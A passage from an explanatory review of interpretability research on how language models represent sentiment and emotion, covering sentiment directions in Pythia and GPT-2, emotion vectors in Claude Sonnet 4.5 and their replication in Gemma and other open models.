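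The researchers also added irrelevant sentences after each preference, about a red hat, for example. The table shows the effect of patching the full stops as a multiple of the effect of patching the phrases before them:

| Irrelevant tokens added | Full stops relative to phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

If a model stores an estimate of someone's feeling, the estimate should persist through a neutral passage, and the experiment shows where Pythia-2.8b stores it. However, the table gives only the ratio, which would also rise if the phrases became less important while the importance of the full stops stayed the same.

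### How much accuracy depends on the direction

Template stories might encourage this kind of storage, so Tigges and colleagues repeated the test on Treebank reviews. They used reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, which made the starting accuracy 100 per cent by construction. They then removed the DAS direction at every layer, either at all tokens or only at commas:

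| Intervention | Accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Remove the direction at every token | 62% | 76% | 71% |
| Remove the direction at commas only | 82% | 36% | 18% |
| Replace whole comma activations with their average | 81% | 38% | 17% |

Removing a few random directions at every token changed accuracy and the logit difference by less than 1 per cent.

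The study's abstract reports the 76 and 36 per cent, while the body reports falls of 38 and 18 points. The figures agree because guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, so only 50 points of the original accuracy are above chance. Falls of 38 and 18 points are 76 and 36 per cent of those 50. The second fall is 47 per cent of the first, which the abstract describes as nearly half.

The commas look less important when measured by logit difference, where their share is 18 out of 71, or about a quarter. Accuracy changes only when a prediction switches between favourable and unfavourable, so a modest loss of sentiment can lower it by many points if a lot of reviews were close to the boundary. A quarter is still a large share for a punctuation mark that the researchers did not place themselves. Replacing the entire comma activation reduced performance about as much as removing one direction from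 it, so nearly all the information at the commas that mattered for this task seems to lie along that direction.

### Do other models store information at punctuation?

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested the role of punctuation in a reasoning task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions such as "Is Harry round?", given the premises that Harry is tall and that tall people are round. They set activations to zero either at the full stops and question marks or at all the other tokens. In GPT-2, the punctuation was necessary and sufficient for good accuracy at five of the 12 layers. This was true at one of the 24 layers in DeepSeek and at none in Gemma.

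Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark. It ends the prompt, and the model presumably produces its answer there, so its importance in the last layers is weak evidence that it stores information about the earlier text. In an experiment closer to the sentiment work, Chauhan and colleagues took two prompts and swapped the activations at their first full stops. If the full stop summarises its sentence, the model should then answer as if the prompt contained the other sentence. The swap worked best at layer 4 in GPT-2 and DeepSeek, with DeepSeek giving the expected answer about 60 per cent of the time, but it had little effect in Gemma.

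Tigges and colleagues had suggested that summaries might become more important as models handle longer texts. Chauhan and colleagues found the reverse across three models: summaries mattered less in models that can handle longer texts, from GPT-2 with the shortest limit to Gemma with the longest. This comparison is not conclusive, because the models differ in many other ways, and the task did not involve sentiment. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Pythia's use of commas carries over to current models.

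*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words from prompts consistently lowered performance, even when GPT-4o was used to make deletions intended to preserve the meaning. The paper interprets this as a sign that models store context at these "filler" tokens. But deleting a comma also changes the text, and a model may be worse at processing unpunctuated English. Tigges and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the commas in place and altering only the model's activations at those positions.

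### Negation

"You never fail" is praise, although "fail" is an unfavourable word. Tigges and colleagues tracked the value along the sentiment direction through GPT-2 small's layers for 27 negated words, including "fail". In the first layers, the value at "fail" was unfavourable. By layer 10, the value had changed sign in 78 per cent of the examples with the PCA direction and in all of them with the logistic probe. The median size of the reversal ranged from 44 per cent with PCA to 107 per cent with DAS.

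Some of the reversal appears to come from individual MLP neurons that write strongly along the sentiment direction. One neuron in layer 3 is active on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate to buy it again". Another, in layer 5, responds to negative words after "didn't" or "doesn't". Two neurons in layer 6 respond to words that signal a contrast, one to "however" after something negative and the other to "but" after "not bad".

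The researchers traced the "not hesitate" neuron further back by comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". A head in layer 1 attends from "hesitate" to "not" in the first sentence, but doesn't attend to "always" in the second. A neuron in layer 2 is active on "hesitate" only in the "always" sentence, so it presumably helps suppress the "not hesitate" neuron there. Tigges and colleagues call these examples anecdotal. Still, the neurons make the word-counting theory less plausible for this model, since the same word contributes to a favourable or an unfavourable value depending on its neighbour.

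*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes a more explicit mechanism, in a model whose MLPs multiply pairs of inputs:

output = sum of (weight × input 1 × input 2) over all pairs of inputs

The circuit's inputs and outputs are features, which are directions found by an automatic method. One output feature responds to words such as "not" and "never" and makes "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next. It depends on two inputs, one for the negation and one that would otherwise make words like "bad" more likely. Each input has almost no effect alone, so the feature works like the AND gate described earlier. In "The room was filthy and the staff were not", for example, the unfavourable context would make the model expect "good" or "nice" after "not". An estimate of attitude is useful for prediction here even though the predicted word has the opposite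 sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows that a model can learn such a mechanism but not how common such mechanisms are.

Researchers disagree about which layers of GPT-2 handle negation. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) measured how much the logit of a target word changes when the context becomes negative, and its patching experiments pointed to layers 4 to 6. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched 8,000 pairs of sentences that differed in negation, sarcasm, intensity and other kinds of context, and concluded that the model handles these mainly in layers 8 to 11.

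Hatua's method of measuring the effect probably explains much of the difference. He trained a sentiment probe on the final layer and recorded how patching changed its output. Patching the last layer or two comes close to replacing the probe's input, so it should have a large effect whichever layers handled the negation. His counts are also hard to reconcile. He reports that 13 of 15 kinds of context have layers 9, 10 and 11 as their top three, but also that seven kinds have their strongest effect in layers 0 to 2. The first half of his study is more convincing. Patching a charged word such as "wonderful" had its largest effects in layers 0 to 3, and these effects varied little between sentences. This is consistent with the model first registering the word and then correcting for its context, with some of the correction under way by layer 3.

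### One direction, or the main one of several?

Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component of several directions that different tasks use. They suspect that it could be split into more specific directions. They also found a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If x is this direction and y is the sentiment direction, then x + y represents positive words and x − y represents negative ones. A model with separate positive and negative directions is therefore mathematically the same as a model with one direction for charge and one for sentiment, so no experiment on the directions alone can decide which description is right.

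Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, measured how much a single sentiment direction leaves out. They used GPT-4o to write short descriptions of 221 events, such as a change to a restaurant booking, each with a good and a bad outcome. Each version was written in eight styles, four defined by tone (such as formal or casual) and four by audience (such as children or specialists), giving 3,536 texts. Du and colleagues ran these through Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with seven or eight billion weights, all trained further to follow instructions. For each event and style, they subtracted the activation for the bad outcome from the activation for the good one. They averaged these differences to get the shared sentiment direction.

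For new events, the average difference pointed almost the same way, with a median cosine similarity between 0.953 and 0.975. In individual pairs, however, the shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference, so removing it left 83 to 91 per cent of the length. Both results are possible because averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair. For example, two pairs with differences of (3, 6) and (3, −6) average (3, 0), although the first number accounts for only 20 per cent of the squared length of each.

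Some of what remained depended on tone and audience. A simple classifier could identify a new pair's tone from the remainder more often than it could with shuffled labels. Erasing a three-dimensional tone or audience subspace cut the measures of that information to between 46 and 64 per cent of their original level, while erasing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

Much of the remainder may represent vocabulary, since describing a well-run change of booking takes different words from describing a botched one, and formal and casual writers choose different words again. Its size therefore does not mean that most of a model's representation of sentiment lies outside the shared direction. Du and colleagues also steered Llama towards a new tone, and GPT-4o judged the steered text a better match for that tone than the controls in 92.8 per cent of comparisons. The outcome stayed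 good or bad, as requested, in 98.7 per cent of the steered texts, which shows that tone can change while sentiment stays the same. But they computed the tone directions by averaging over good and bad outcomes, so the steering does not show whether the model uses the tone-dependent part of the sentiment difference.

A direction can also account for most of the effect on a prediction even if it accounts for little of the difference between two texts' activations. In GPT-2's circuit, the sentiment direction produced about 73 per cent of the effect, whatever its share of the activations. The evidence so far best fits one shared direction with a large causal role. Activations also vary in other, partly systematic ways, and whether the model uses this variation is mostly untested.

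The circuit is incomplete. Tigges and colleagues studied attention heads almost exclusively, although they suspect that MLPs handle much of the negation. They add that backup components may have hidden the importance of some parts, and that small datasets and the many possible choices of method and measure make it easy to get flattering results by accident. In all their main tests, the model has to predict a verdict or a mood straight after a text that expresses one. They did not measure how much removing the direction raises the loss on ordinary text, so its value for the models' training task, predicting every next token of a web page, is still unknown.

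## Decoding studies in larger models: from one sentiment axis to many emotions

Tigges and colleagues compared a model's average activations on favourable and unfavourable texts and found one direction for sentiment. The same averaging works for fear, pride or boredom if there is enough labelled text, and researchers have since used it to look for dozens of emotions at once in much larger models. Most of these studies only decode emotions from activations, which doesn't show whether the model uses the directions they find.

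The most detailed of these studies comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and found a direction for each in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call these directions emotion vectors.

### Building an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 itself write the texts, which were one-paragraph stories in which a character experiences a specified emotion. They used 100 topics, with 12 stories for each topic and emotion, which makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. Every emotion had the same topics, which keeps differences in topic out of the vectors.

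The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream. They averaged it over each story's tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then over all the stories for an emotion. Most of their results come from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. If a(e) is the average for emotion e, and a is the average over all 171 emotions, the raw vector is:

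raw v(e) = a(e) − a

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction by Claude. It also makes each vector depend on which emotion words are on the list. If the list had fifty more words for joy, the average would move towards joy and every vector would change.

Some unrelated variation remained, so the researchers also ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the main directions in which those activations varied. They took enough of these directions, p₁ to pₖ, to cover half of the variance and removed them from every vector:

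v(e) = raw v(e) − [raw v(e) · p₁] p₁ − … − [raw v(e) · pₖ] pₖ

Each subtraction is the same calculation as ablating a direction, applied to the emotion vectors themselves. Cleaning could also remove real information about an emotion if text expresses that emotion partly through a property that also varies in neutral text, such as sentence length. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings also hold for the raw vectors.

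They first checked the vectors by running the model on a large collection of other documents, and confirmed that the passages with the highest values along each vector illustrated that vector's emotion. They also multiplied each vector by the table that turns the residual stream into logits. The "desperate" vector raised the scores of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raised those of "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

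### The valence and arousal map

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. In Sonnet 4.5, the first component held 26 per cent of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second held 15 per cent and separated serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. (Some of the study's figures give 27 and 14 per cent instead.)

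The researchers compared these positions with human ratings from an earlier psychological study, using the 45 emotion words that appeared in both studies. The first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and the second with the arousal ratings at 0.66. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relationship accounts for about 66 per cent of the variation in valence and 44 per cent in arousal.

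The first axis resembles the sentiment direction, and the second separates rage from gloom. But together they account for only about 41 per cent of the variance among the vectors. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten clusters, they got recognisable groups of emotions, such as joy with excitement, sadness with grief, and anger with hostility.

### Repeating the study on open models

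Sonnet 4.5 was trained further as an assistant after learning to predict text, so its map alone can't show that text prediction is enough to produce one. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) built a map the same way for the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which was trained only to predict text. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he had Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the published prompt. The first two components explained 26.7 and 13.4 per cent of the variance, very close to the figures for Claude.

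Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, did a smaller study of two assistant models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and the researchers ran both models on both sets of stories.

| Study | Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
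| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, base | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The lower two rows give the best result over all layers and both sets of stories, which inflates them a little, and they use a different set of human ratings. The upper two rows are imprecise because they cover only 45 rated emotions. Hollowell's 95 per cent interval for valence runs from 0.54 to 0.85, which includes the value for Claude.

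The valence axis is more robust than the arousal axis. Van der Ben and colleagues found an arousal correlation of at most 0.21 in either model on stories that Apertus wrote, and the correlation roughly doubled on stories that Gemma wrote. They suspect this is because Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. In Gemma 2, the arousal axis also depended on the list of emotions. When Hollowell repeated his analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, arousal no longer appeared on the second component in two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. He therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated, even though his main arousal correlation is 0.01 higher than Anthropic's.

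The depth at which valence appears also varies between models. In Apertus, the first component had almost no correlation with valence until about halfway through the network. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked before the middle and then collapsed, although the overall arrangement of the vectors stayed similar. Its later layers probably still contain information about valence, but valence is no longer the largest difference between emotions.

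The boundaries between families are also unclear. Hollowell sorted Gemma's vectors into ten clusters 50 times from different random starting points. The average agreement between two runs was 0.686, on a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The core members of the joy, anger and fear families stayed together, but words such as "infatuated" and "bored" moved between families. This is weak evidence for any fixed hierarchy of emotions in the model.

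He also examined which token each vector peaked on in ordinary documents. For about 53 per cent of the vectors, it was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word, compared with 66 per cent for random directions. The vector's own emotion word appeared in 148 of the highest-scoring documents, but the peak fell on that word in only nine. The vectors pick out emotional passages much better than emotional words. One possible reason is that Gemma stores summaries at neutral tokens, as Pythia does at commas. But many of the numerals came from tags that replaced people's names in one of the datasets, so the peaks may equally be a quirk of the data.

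### Other texts and other methods

All these vectors come from stories by language models, which may express emotion in a more stereotyped way than people do. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested whether directions from artificial text carry over to human writing. They started with neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express various emotions, and found the main directions of variation in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 and Ministral. They then turned to eight human-written datasets, including tweets, news headlines, Hindi short stories and German plays of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. (The abstract counts five languages, but the list of datasets names six.)

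The average activation for each emotion in human-written text pointed in much the same direction as the average for artificial sentences, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94, and the match was almost as close in other languages as in English. The distances between emotions were less well preserved, especially in OLMo, whose tuned version showed severe distortion in about half its layers. Linear probes identified the emotion in human-written text with an accuracy of only 39 to 47 per cent, which is above chance, but the emotions were far less cleanly separated than in the artificial sentences.

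Reichman and colleagues also interpret the first component as valence, but they assign dominance (the sense of being in control) to the second, approach or avoidance to the third, and arousal to the fourth. They base these names on the order of a small set of emotions along each axis, and several names could fit the same order. Gemma's arousal axis moved when the list of emotions was shortened, so differences between the emotion lists could also explain much of the disagreement with Anthropic's map.

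When they tested individual neurons in Llama's base model, they found that an average of 75 per cent in each layer distinguished one of six basic emotions from the others with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. For sadness, the figure was 98 per cent. The score uses a neuron's highest value anywhere in a text, which tends to be higher in longer texts. If the sad texts were consistently longer or shorter than the rest, almost every neuron would appear to detect sadness. The result fits the view that emotion is widely distributed across neurons, but the 98 per cent figure is hard to trust.

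Sparse autoencoders give a more economical description. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃ + …

Here the f's are the features, and nearly all the z's are zero for any given activation. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used dictionaries of up to 131,072 features in two families of models. It reports that the emotional features predict how people perceive emotion in several languages.

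*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) went beyond decoding by ablating candidate features and keeping those whose removal mainly affected particular emotions. An average of 251 features per model, or 3.3 per layer for each emotion, accounted for a substantial part of the effect on the logits of the emotion words. These features emerged mostly in the middle and late layers. A model can have both a few hundred such features and thousands of emotional neurons, because a single direction can have small weights on most of the neurons in a layer. As with the speech models described earlier, the task was only to name an emotion.

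Valence alone takes very little data to find. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) found a valence direction in Qwen3-8B using only nine category names and about 450 unlabelled sentences. This direction, along which the averages for the nine emotions varied most, separated positive from negative text with a score of 0.787 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

### What changes with size

If better prediction requires better models of people's feelings, larger models of the same family should represent emotion more fully. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, tested this on models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Their data were about 400,000 Reddit comments and artificial posts in seven classes, six emotions and "neutral". The table compares a small neural-network probe on the base model's final layer with simply prompting a model to name the emotion:

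| Model | Probe on the base model | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 69.1% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73.5% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.5% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 76.8% |

From the smallest to the largest Qwen model, the probe's accuracy rose by less than 7 points, while accuracy from prompting rose by almost 28. The smallest model already had most of the decodable information about these broad categories, and larger models were mainly better at giving the answer when prompted. Part of that improvement may not be real. The labels came from Qwen3-32B rather than from people, so a larger Qwen model could score better simply by agreeing more with Qwen3-32B.

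Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, applied Anthropic's full method to Gemma 2 at three sizes. The results for the base models were:

| | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component | 31.6% | 29.8% | 26.7% |
| Correlation with valence | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.720 |
| Correlation with arousal | 0.499 | 0.577 | 0.668 |
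| Effective number of dimensions | 6.90 | 7.34 | 8.39 |

The last row is the participation ratio, which equals (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the components. It is 1 if one component holds all the variance and 8 if eight components share it equally. Hollowell had predicted that valence would dominate more in larger models, but found the opposite. The larger models still had a valence axis, but it accounted for a smaller share of the variation, as one would expect if these models distinguished more among emotions that are equally pleasant or unpleasant. But a simple classifier picked the right emotion out of 171 about equally well at every model size, so the extra dimensions did not make the emotions easier to tell apart.

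The growth in the arousal correlation with model size is doubtful because it depends on which layer of the 2B model is used. Two-thirds of the way through that model's 26 layers falls between layers 17 and 18, and Hollowell had chosen layer 17 in advance. At layer 18 the correlation is 0.656, which leaves almost no difference between the smallest model and the largest.

Gemma's sizes also differ in training. The 2B and 9B models learned from the outputs of a larger model, whereas the 27B model learned from scratch, so differences between the smaller models and the 27B model may not come from size. This applies to the sharpest contrast in the study. Multiplying an emotion vector by the output table ranks the word for that emotion fairly high from the first layer in the smaller models, but only from layer 23 of 46 in the 27B model. Hollowell adds that this method may itself fail in the 27B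 model's early layers.

Tuning the Gemma models as assistants changed the map of emotions only slightly. Averaged over the three sizes, the valence correlation rose by 0.056 and the arousal correlation fell by 0.083, and neither change passed the test set in advance. The arrangement of emotions in Gemma therefore comes largely from learning to predict text.

Hollowell also describes a study by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg of a single pain direction in 25 models with 2 to 72 billion weights. The direction separated painful sentences from matched controls about equally well at all sizes, with scores of 0.87 to 1.00. Small models already scored near the maximum, so the test leaves little room for larger ones to improve.

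These comparisons measure how easily emotions can be told apart and how their vectors spread out. None compares models of different sizes by how many components process emotion or how much that processing lowers the loss, so they don't settle whether larger models develop more extensive mechanisms for emotion. The most detailed results come from Anthropic's study of a single Claude model.

### The objection from word embeddings

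Before any layer runs, a transformer looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Embeddings already place "scared" near "afraid" because the two words appear in similar contexts, so a map of emotions might reflect only the vocabulary of the stories. Sofroniew and colleagues concede much of this. They write of the map, "We do not regard these findings as particularly surprising", and expect that a simple embedding model would give a similar one, so they treat the geometry as a sanity check.

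Hollowell measured how much of the map the embeddings account for. He built Gemma's emotion vectors again from the same stories, but averaged only the tokens' embeddings, so that word order and context had no effect:

| | Embeddings only | Two-thirds of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with valence | 0.479 | 0.720 |
| Correlation with arousal | 0.179 | 0.668 |
| Variance on the first component | 23.1% | 26.7% |
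| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |

The emotion families and the similarities between neighbouring emotions were largely there from the start. None of the 300 stories in a sample contained the name of its own emotion, so the information must have come from other words, perhaps ones like "trembling" or "sobbed", which is the kind of word tally sceptics have in mind.

Agreement between models is weak evidence for the same reason. To compare model sizes, Hollowell rotated and rescaled the 2B model's vectors to fit the 27B model's, using four-fifths of the emotions at a time. The vector for each emotion he had left out landed closest to the 27B model's vector for the same emotion. But when he split the stories by topic and compared only their word counts, about 88 per cent of the emotions still matched correctly.

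Zhang and Zhong's probe performed at chance on the embeddings and reached 64 per cent a quarter of the way through Qwen3-4B. This is not the rebuttal it seems to be, because the probe read only the last token of each text. That token's embedding contains nothing about the words before it, so the probe would have failed however much emotional information the other embeddings contained.

The rise in the arousal correlation from 0.18 to 0.67 is better evidence that the layers add something, although the rise depends on the long list of emotions. Texts that keep the same words but change the situation provide even better evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied X from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The values along the emotion vectors, measured just before the assistant replied, changed with the dose.

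In another version, a cheerful user has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of the drug, says the pain is gone and asks for more. At the digit that changes, the early layers showed no clear difference in emotion. In the later layers, the value along the "terrified" vector was higher for the dangerous dose, and the gap was largest just before the reply. The model has to combine the number with the drug to produce this gap. An average of embeddings could not produce it, because replacing a 1 with an 8 would change the average by the same amount in a sentence of equal length about steps walked.

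A third prompt tests whether such information lasts. The user says that a ten-year marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words either way. In the early layers, the difference in the "happy" value almost disappeared once the wording was the same, but in the late layers it persisted through the description of the party to the start of the reply. We would expect this if the model kept a lasting estimate of feeling, though here the estimate only had to last for about a sentence.

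These results come from a few hand-written prompts, not a large test with a success rate, and from a model trained as an assistant. The closest attempt on a base model failed. Hollowell tested Gemma on 12 of Anthropic's prompts that evoke an emotion without naming it, and the vector for the intended emotion never had the highest value. After he corrected for each vector's usual level, the intended one was always among the top 15 of 171, but he added that correction after seeing the failure and doesn't count the result as a finding. He also measured at the end of the user's message, where even Claude's values are less informative about the reply. So there is good evidence that base models contain the map of emotions, but much less evidence that they adjust it to a situation as Claude does.

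The dose prompts also suggest that the vectors don't simply track the author's feeling. The user who has taken 8,000 mg feels great, yet the "terrified" value rises while the model is still processing that user's words.

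## Tests of whose emotion is represented: author, character, speaker or next phrase

The "terrified" value in the Tylenol prompt may represent how an informed reader would feel, how alarmed the reply will sound, or simply how dangerous the situation is. This ambiguity hardly matters in a product review, because the author is also the narrator and usually the only character, and the tone of most sentences matches the author's opinion. Researchers need texts in which these things differ to find out which of them a model represents.

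### A cheerful letter about a grieving friend

Here is an invented passage from a letter:

*The wedding was a joy from start to finish. I sat beside Ruth, whose husband died in March. She smiled at the bride and said, "I still lay the table for two." Then the band struck up, and we danced until midnight. I must write to Ruth.*

The table shows what four kinds of estimate would give at five points:

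| Point in the text | Author | Present speaker | Tone of the latest words | Next phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "start to finish" | cheerful | cheerful | cheerful | cheerful |
| opening quotation mark | cheerful | grieving | cheerful | grieving |
| "lay the table" | cheerful | grieving | neutral | grieving |
| "the band struck up" | cheerful | cheerful | cheerful | cheerful |
| final "Ruth" | cheerful | cheerful | neutral | concerned |

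An estimate of the author's feeling should stay cheerful throughout. A record of local tone would turn sad at "died" but would not reflect the grief in Ruth's own words, because none of them is sad in itself. A model could also keep a separate record for each character. Ruth's would still be "grieving" during the dancing, and the model could use it when her name came up again. If the passage came from a novel, the novelist would be another person, whose mood might differ from that of everyone at the wedding.

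A model needs several of these estimates to predict text well. Ruth's grief helps predict what she says, and the narrator's cheerfulness helps predict what follows the closing quotation mark. A model that estimated only the author's mood would predict that Ruth talks like the narrator. *LitArc-Bench* (2026), a test of how readers' feelings change during a story, cites earlier work in which narration and dialogue followed different emotional courses. The emotion represented could also be the reader's. *EmoBank* (2022), a collection of English sentences, rates the writer's emotion and the reader's separately.

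### Authors who named their own emotions

The obvious way to find out what an author felt is to ask them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) uses crowd-enVENT, a collection in which people describe an event that made them feel a particular emotion. It contains 6,600 descriptions, and five readers later judged the emotion in each of 1,200 of them (*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, 2025).

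The writers also rated their events on 21 appraisals, which are judgements such as how pleasant the event was and who was responsible for it. According to appraisal theory in psychology, emotions arise from such judgements. For example, people tend to feel guilty about a bad event they caused themselves and angry about one somebody else caused. The writer of "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" reported pride and gave the event 5 out of 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other people's responsibility. The writer of "A housemate came at me with a knife" reported fear and gave the opposite ratings.

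Tak and colleagues asked ten instruction-tuned models to name the emotion in one word, and compared the logits of the 13 options. The models agreed with the writer at least about 40 per cent of the time. Human readers did so about 50 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 7 per cent.

The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the prompt's last token, where the model is about to answer. In the smallest model, a Llama with one billion weights, accuracy levelled off at layer 10 of 16. They also copied attention outputs at the last token from one prompt into another, several layers at a time. In this model, the answer changed to the first prompt's emotion only when the copied layers covered those around 9 to 11. Setting the attention outputs to zero also did the most damage at these layers. At about the same depth, the last token began to attend to the emotional words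 in the description.

The model therefore seems to collect much of the emotional evidence just before it names the emotion. Across the final tokens of the Llama model's prompts, the signal grew steadily towards the last token and did not stand out at the end of the description. These results concern the emotion needed for the next word and do not show how much of the estimate the model had formed while reading.

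### Changing the appraisal

Tak and colleagues also tested whether the models use appraisals. For each appraisal, they trained a probe with weights v to predict the writer's rating from the activation x:

predicted rating = v · x + b

The weights for different appraisals overlap, so adding v to the activation could change several predicted ratings at once. To avoid this, the researchers removed the part of v that was a linear combination of the other appraisals' weights, scaled the remainder to length 1, and steered with it.

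Suppose a model has two units, and the weights for predicting ratings are (1, 0) for pleasantness and (0.6, 0.8) for other people's responsibility. Removing the overlap with pleasantness from the responsibility weights leaves (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after scaling. Adding (0, 1) to the units' activations raises the predicted responsibility rating by 0.8 and leaves the pleasantness rating unchanged.

At layer 9 of the small Llama model, raising other people's responsibility made "anger" a more common answer, and lowering it made "guilt" more common. Raising pleasantness produced more joy and pride, while lowering it produced more sadness, guilt and anger. The same changes had no useful effect in late layers and gave psychologically implausible results in early ones. (A test that raised pleasantness and other people's responsibility together is hard to interpret, because the paper reports more pride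 in one place and more joy in another.)

The shifts from guilt to anger are hard to explain if the model only matches emotional words, because the text stayed the same and both emotions are unpleasant. However, the researchers caution that appraisals might correlate with emotions inside the model rather than cause them.

This study cannot separate the author's emotion from the character's, because every writer describes an event from their own life. The labels record what writers felt during the event, so in that sense they describe the character. The person threatened with a knife, for example, may have been calm when writing about it. The analysis of the models' internals also covers only the descriptions for which the model's label matched the writer's, at least 2,700 for each model. This leaves out the cases where the writer's feeling was hardest to infer from the text.

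### Writers' labels and readers' labels

Readers often misjudge what an author felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), authors labelled the emotions in their own posts, and other people and language models then tried to identify them. Agreement with the authors, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), never exceeded 0.45 for either the people or the models, although the models did better than the people on most emotions.

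Asking more readers hardly helps to identify an author's emotion, according to *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026). A model that used both the text and image of social media posts identified authors' fear (F1 of 0.56 against 0.45) and surprise (0.50 against 0.34) better than a majority vote of readers. The readers were slightly better at identifying sadness (0.63 against 0.60).

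*Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) trained a model on the labels that authors had given their own posts. The model predicted new authors' labels better than readers did, with an F1 of 0.181 against 0.151. Its predictions matched the readers' labels even more closely, with an F1 of 0.246, probably because a model can learn only the part of an author's feeling that shows in the text, and readers also judge from the text.

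A text may contain evidence of the writer's emotion that readers overlook. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) used Japanese posts labelled by the writer and three readers. Its model could detect writers' anger that readers had missed, and the expressions that revealed it had no openly angry meaning. A language model trained on enough such text could in principle learn these expressions too.

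These four studies compare predictions rather than internal representations. A more direct test would be to train two probes on the same activations, one on writers' labels and one on readers' labels, and compare them on texts where the labels disagree. The 1,200 crowd-enVENT descriptions that have both kinds of label would be suitable.

### The user's emotion and the reply's emotion

A user's feelings can differ sharply from the tone of an assistant's reply. Sofroniew and colleagues prepared eight messages that should produce this difference. In one, the user dismisses weeks of sharp chest pains, and in another, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Every message ends with "What do you think?"

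The researchers measured the values along Claude's emotion vectors at a full stop near the end of the user's message, and again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.11. The value along the "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user's mood.

They then let Claude write 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the values over those tokens. This average correlated at 0.87 with the values at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the user's punctuation. The colon values account for about 76 per cent of the variation in the average, and the punctuation values for only 35 per cent. The colon is the same token in every conversation and expresses no emotion itself, so its value must come from the context, and that value predicts the emotion in the reply.

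The correlation of 0.11 is hard to reconcile with the other two. If all three came from the same data, correlations of 0.11 and 0.87 would allow a correlation of at most about 0.59 between message and reply, and only if the reply's values were almost exactly a weighted sum of the other two sets of values. The researchers more likely computed the 0.11 from a different selection of vectors or tokens. The contrast between 0.87 and 0.59 is therefore firmer evidence, though it comes from only eight prompts.

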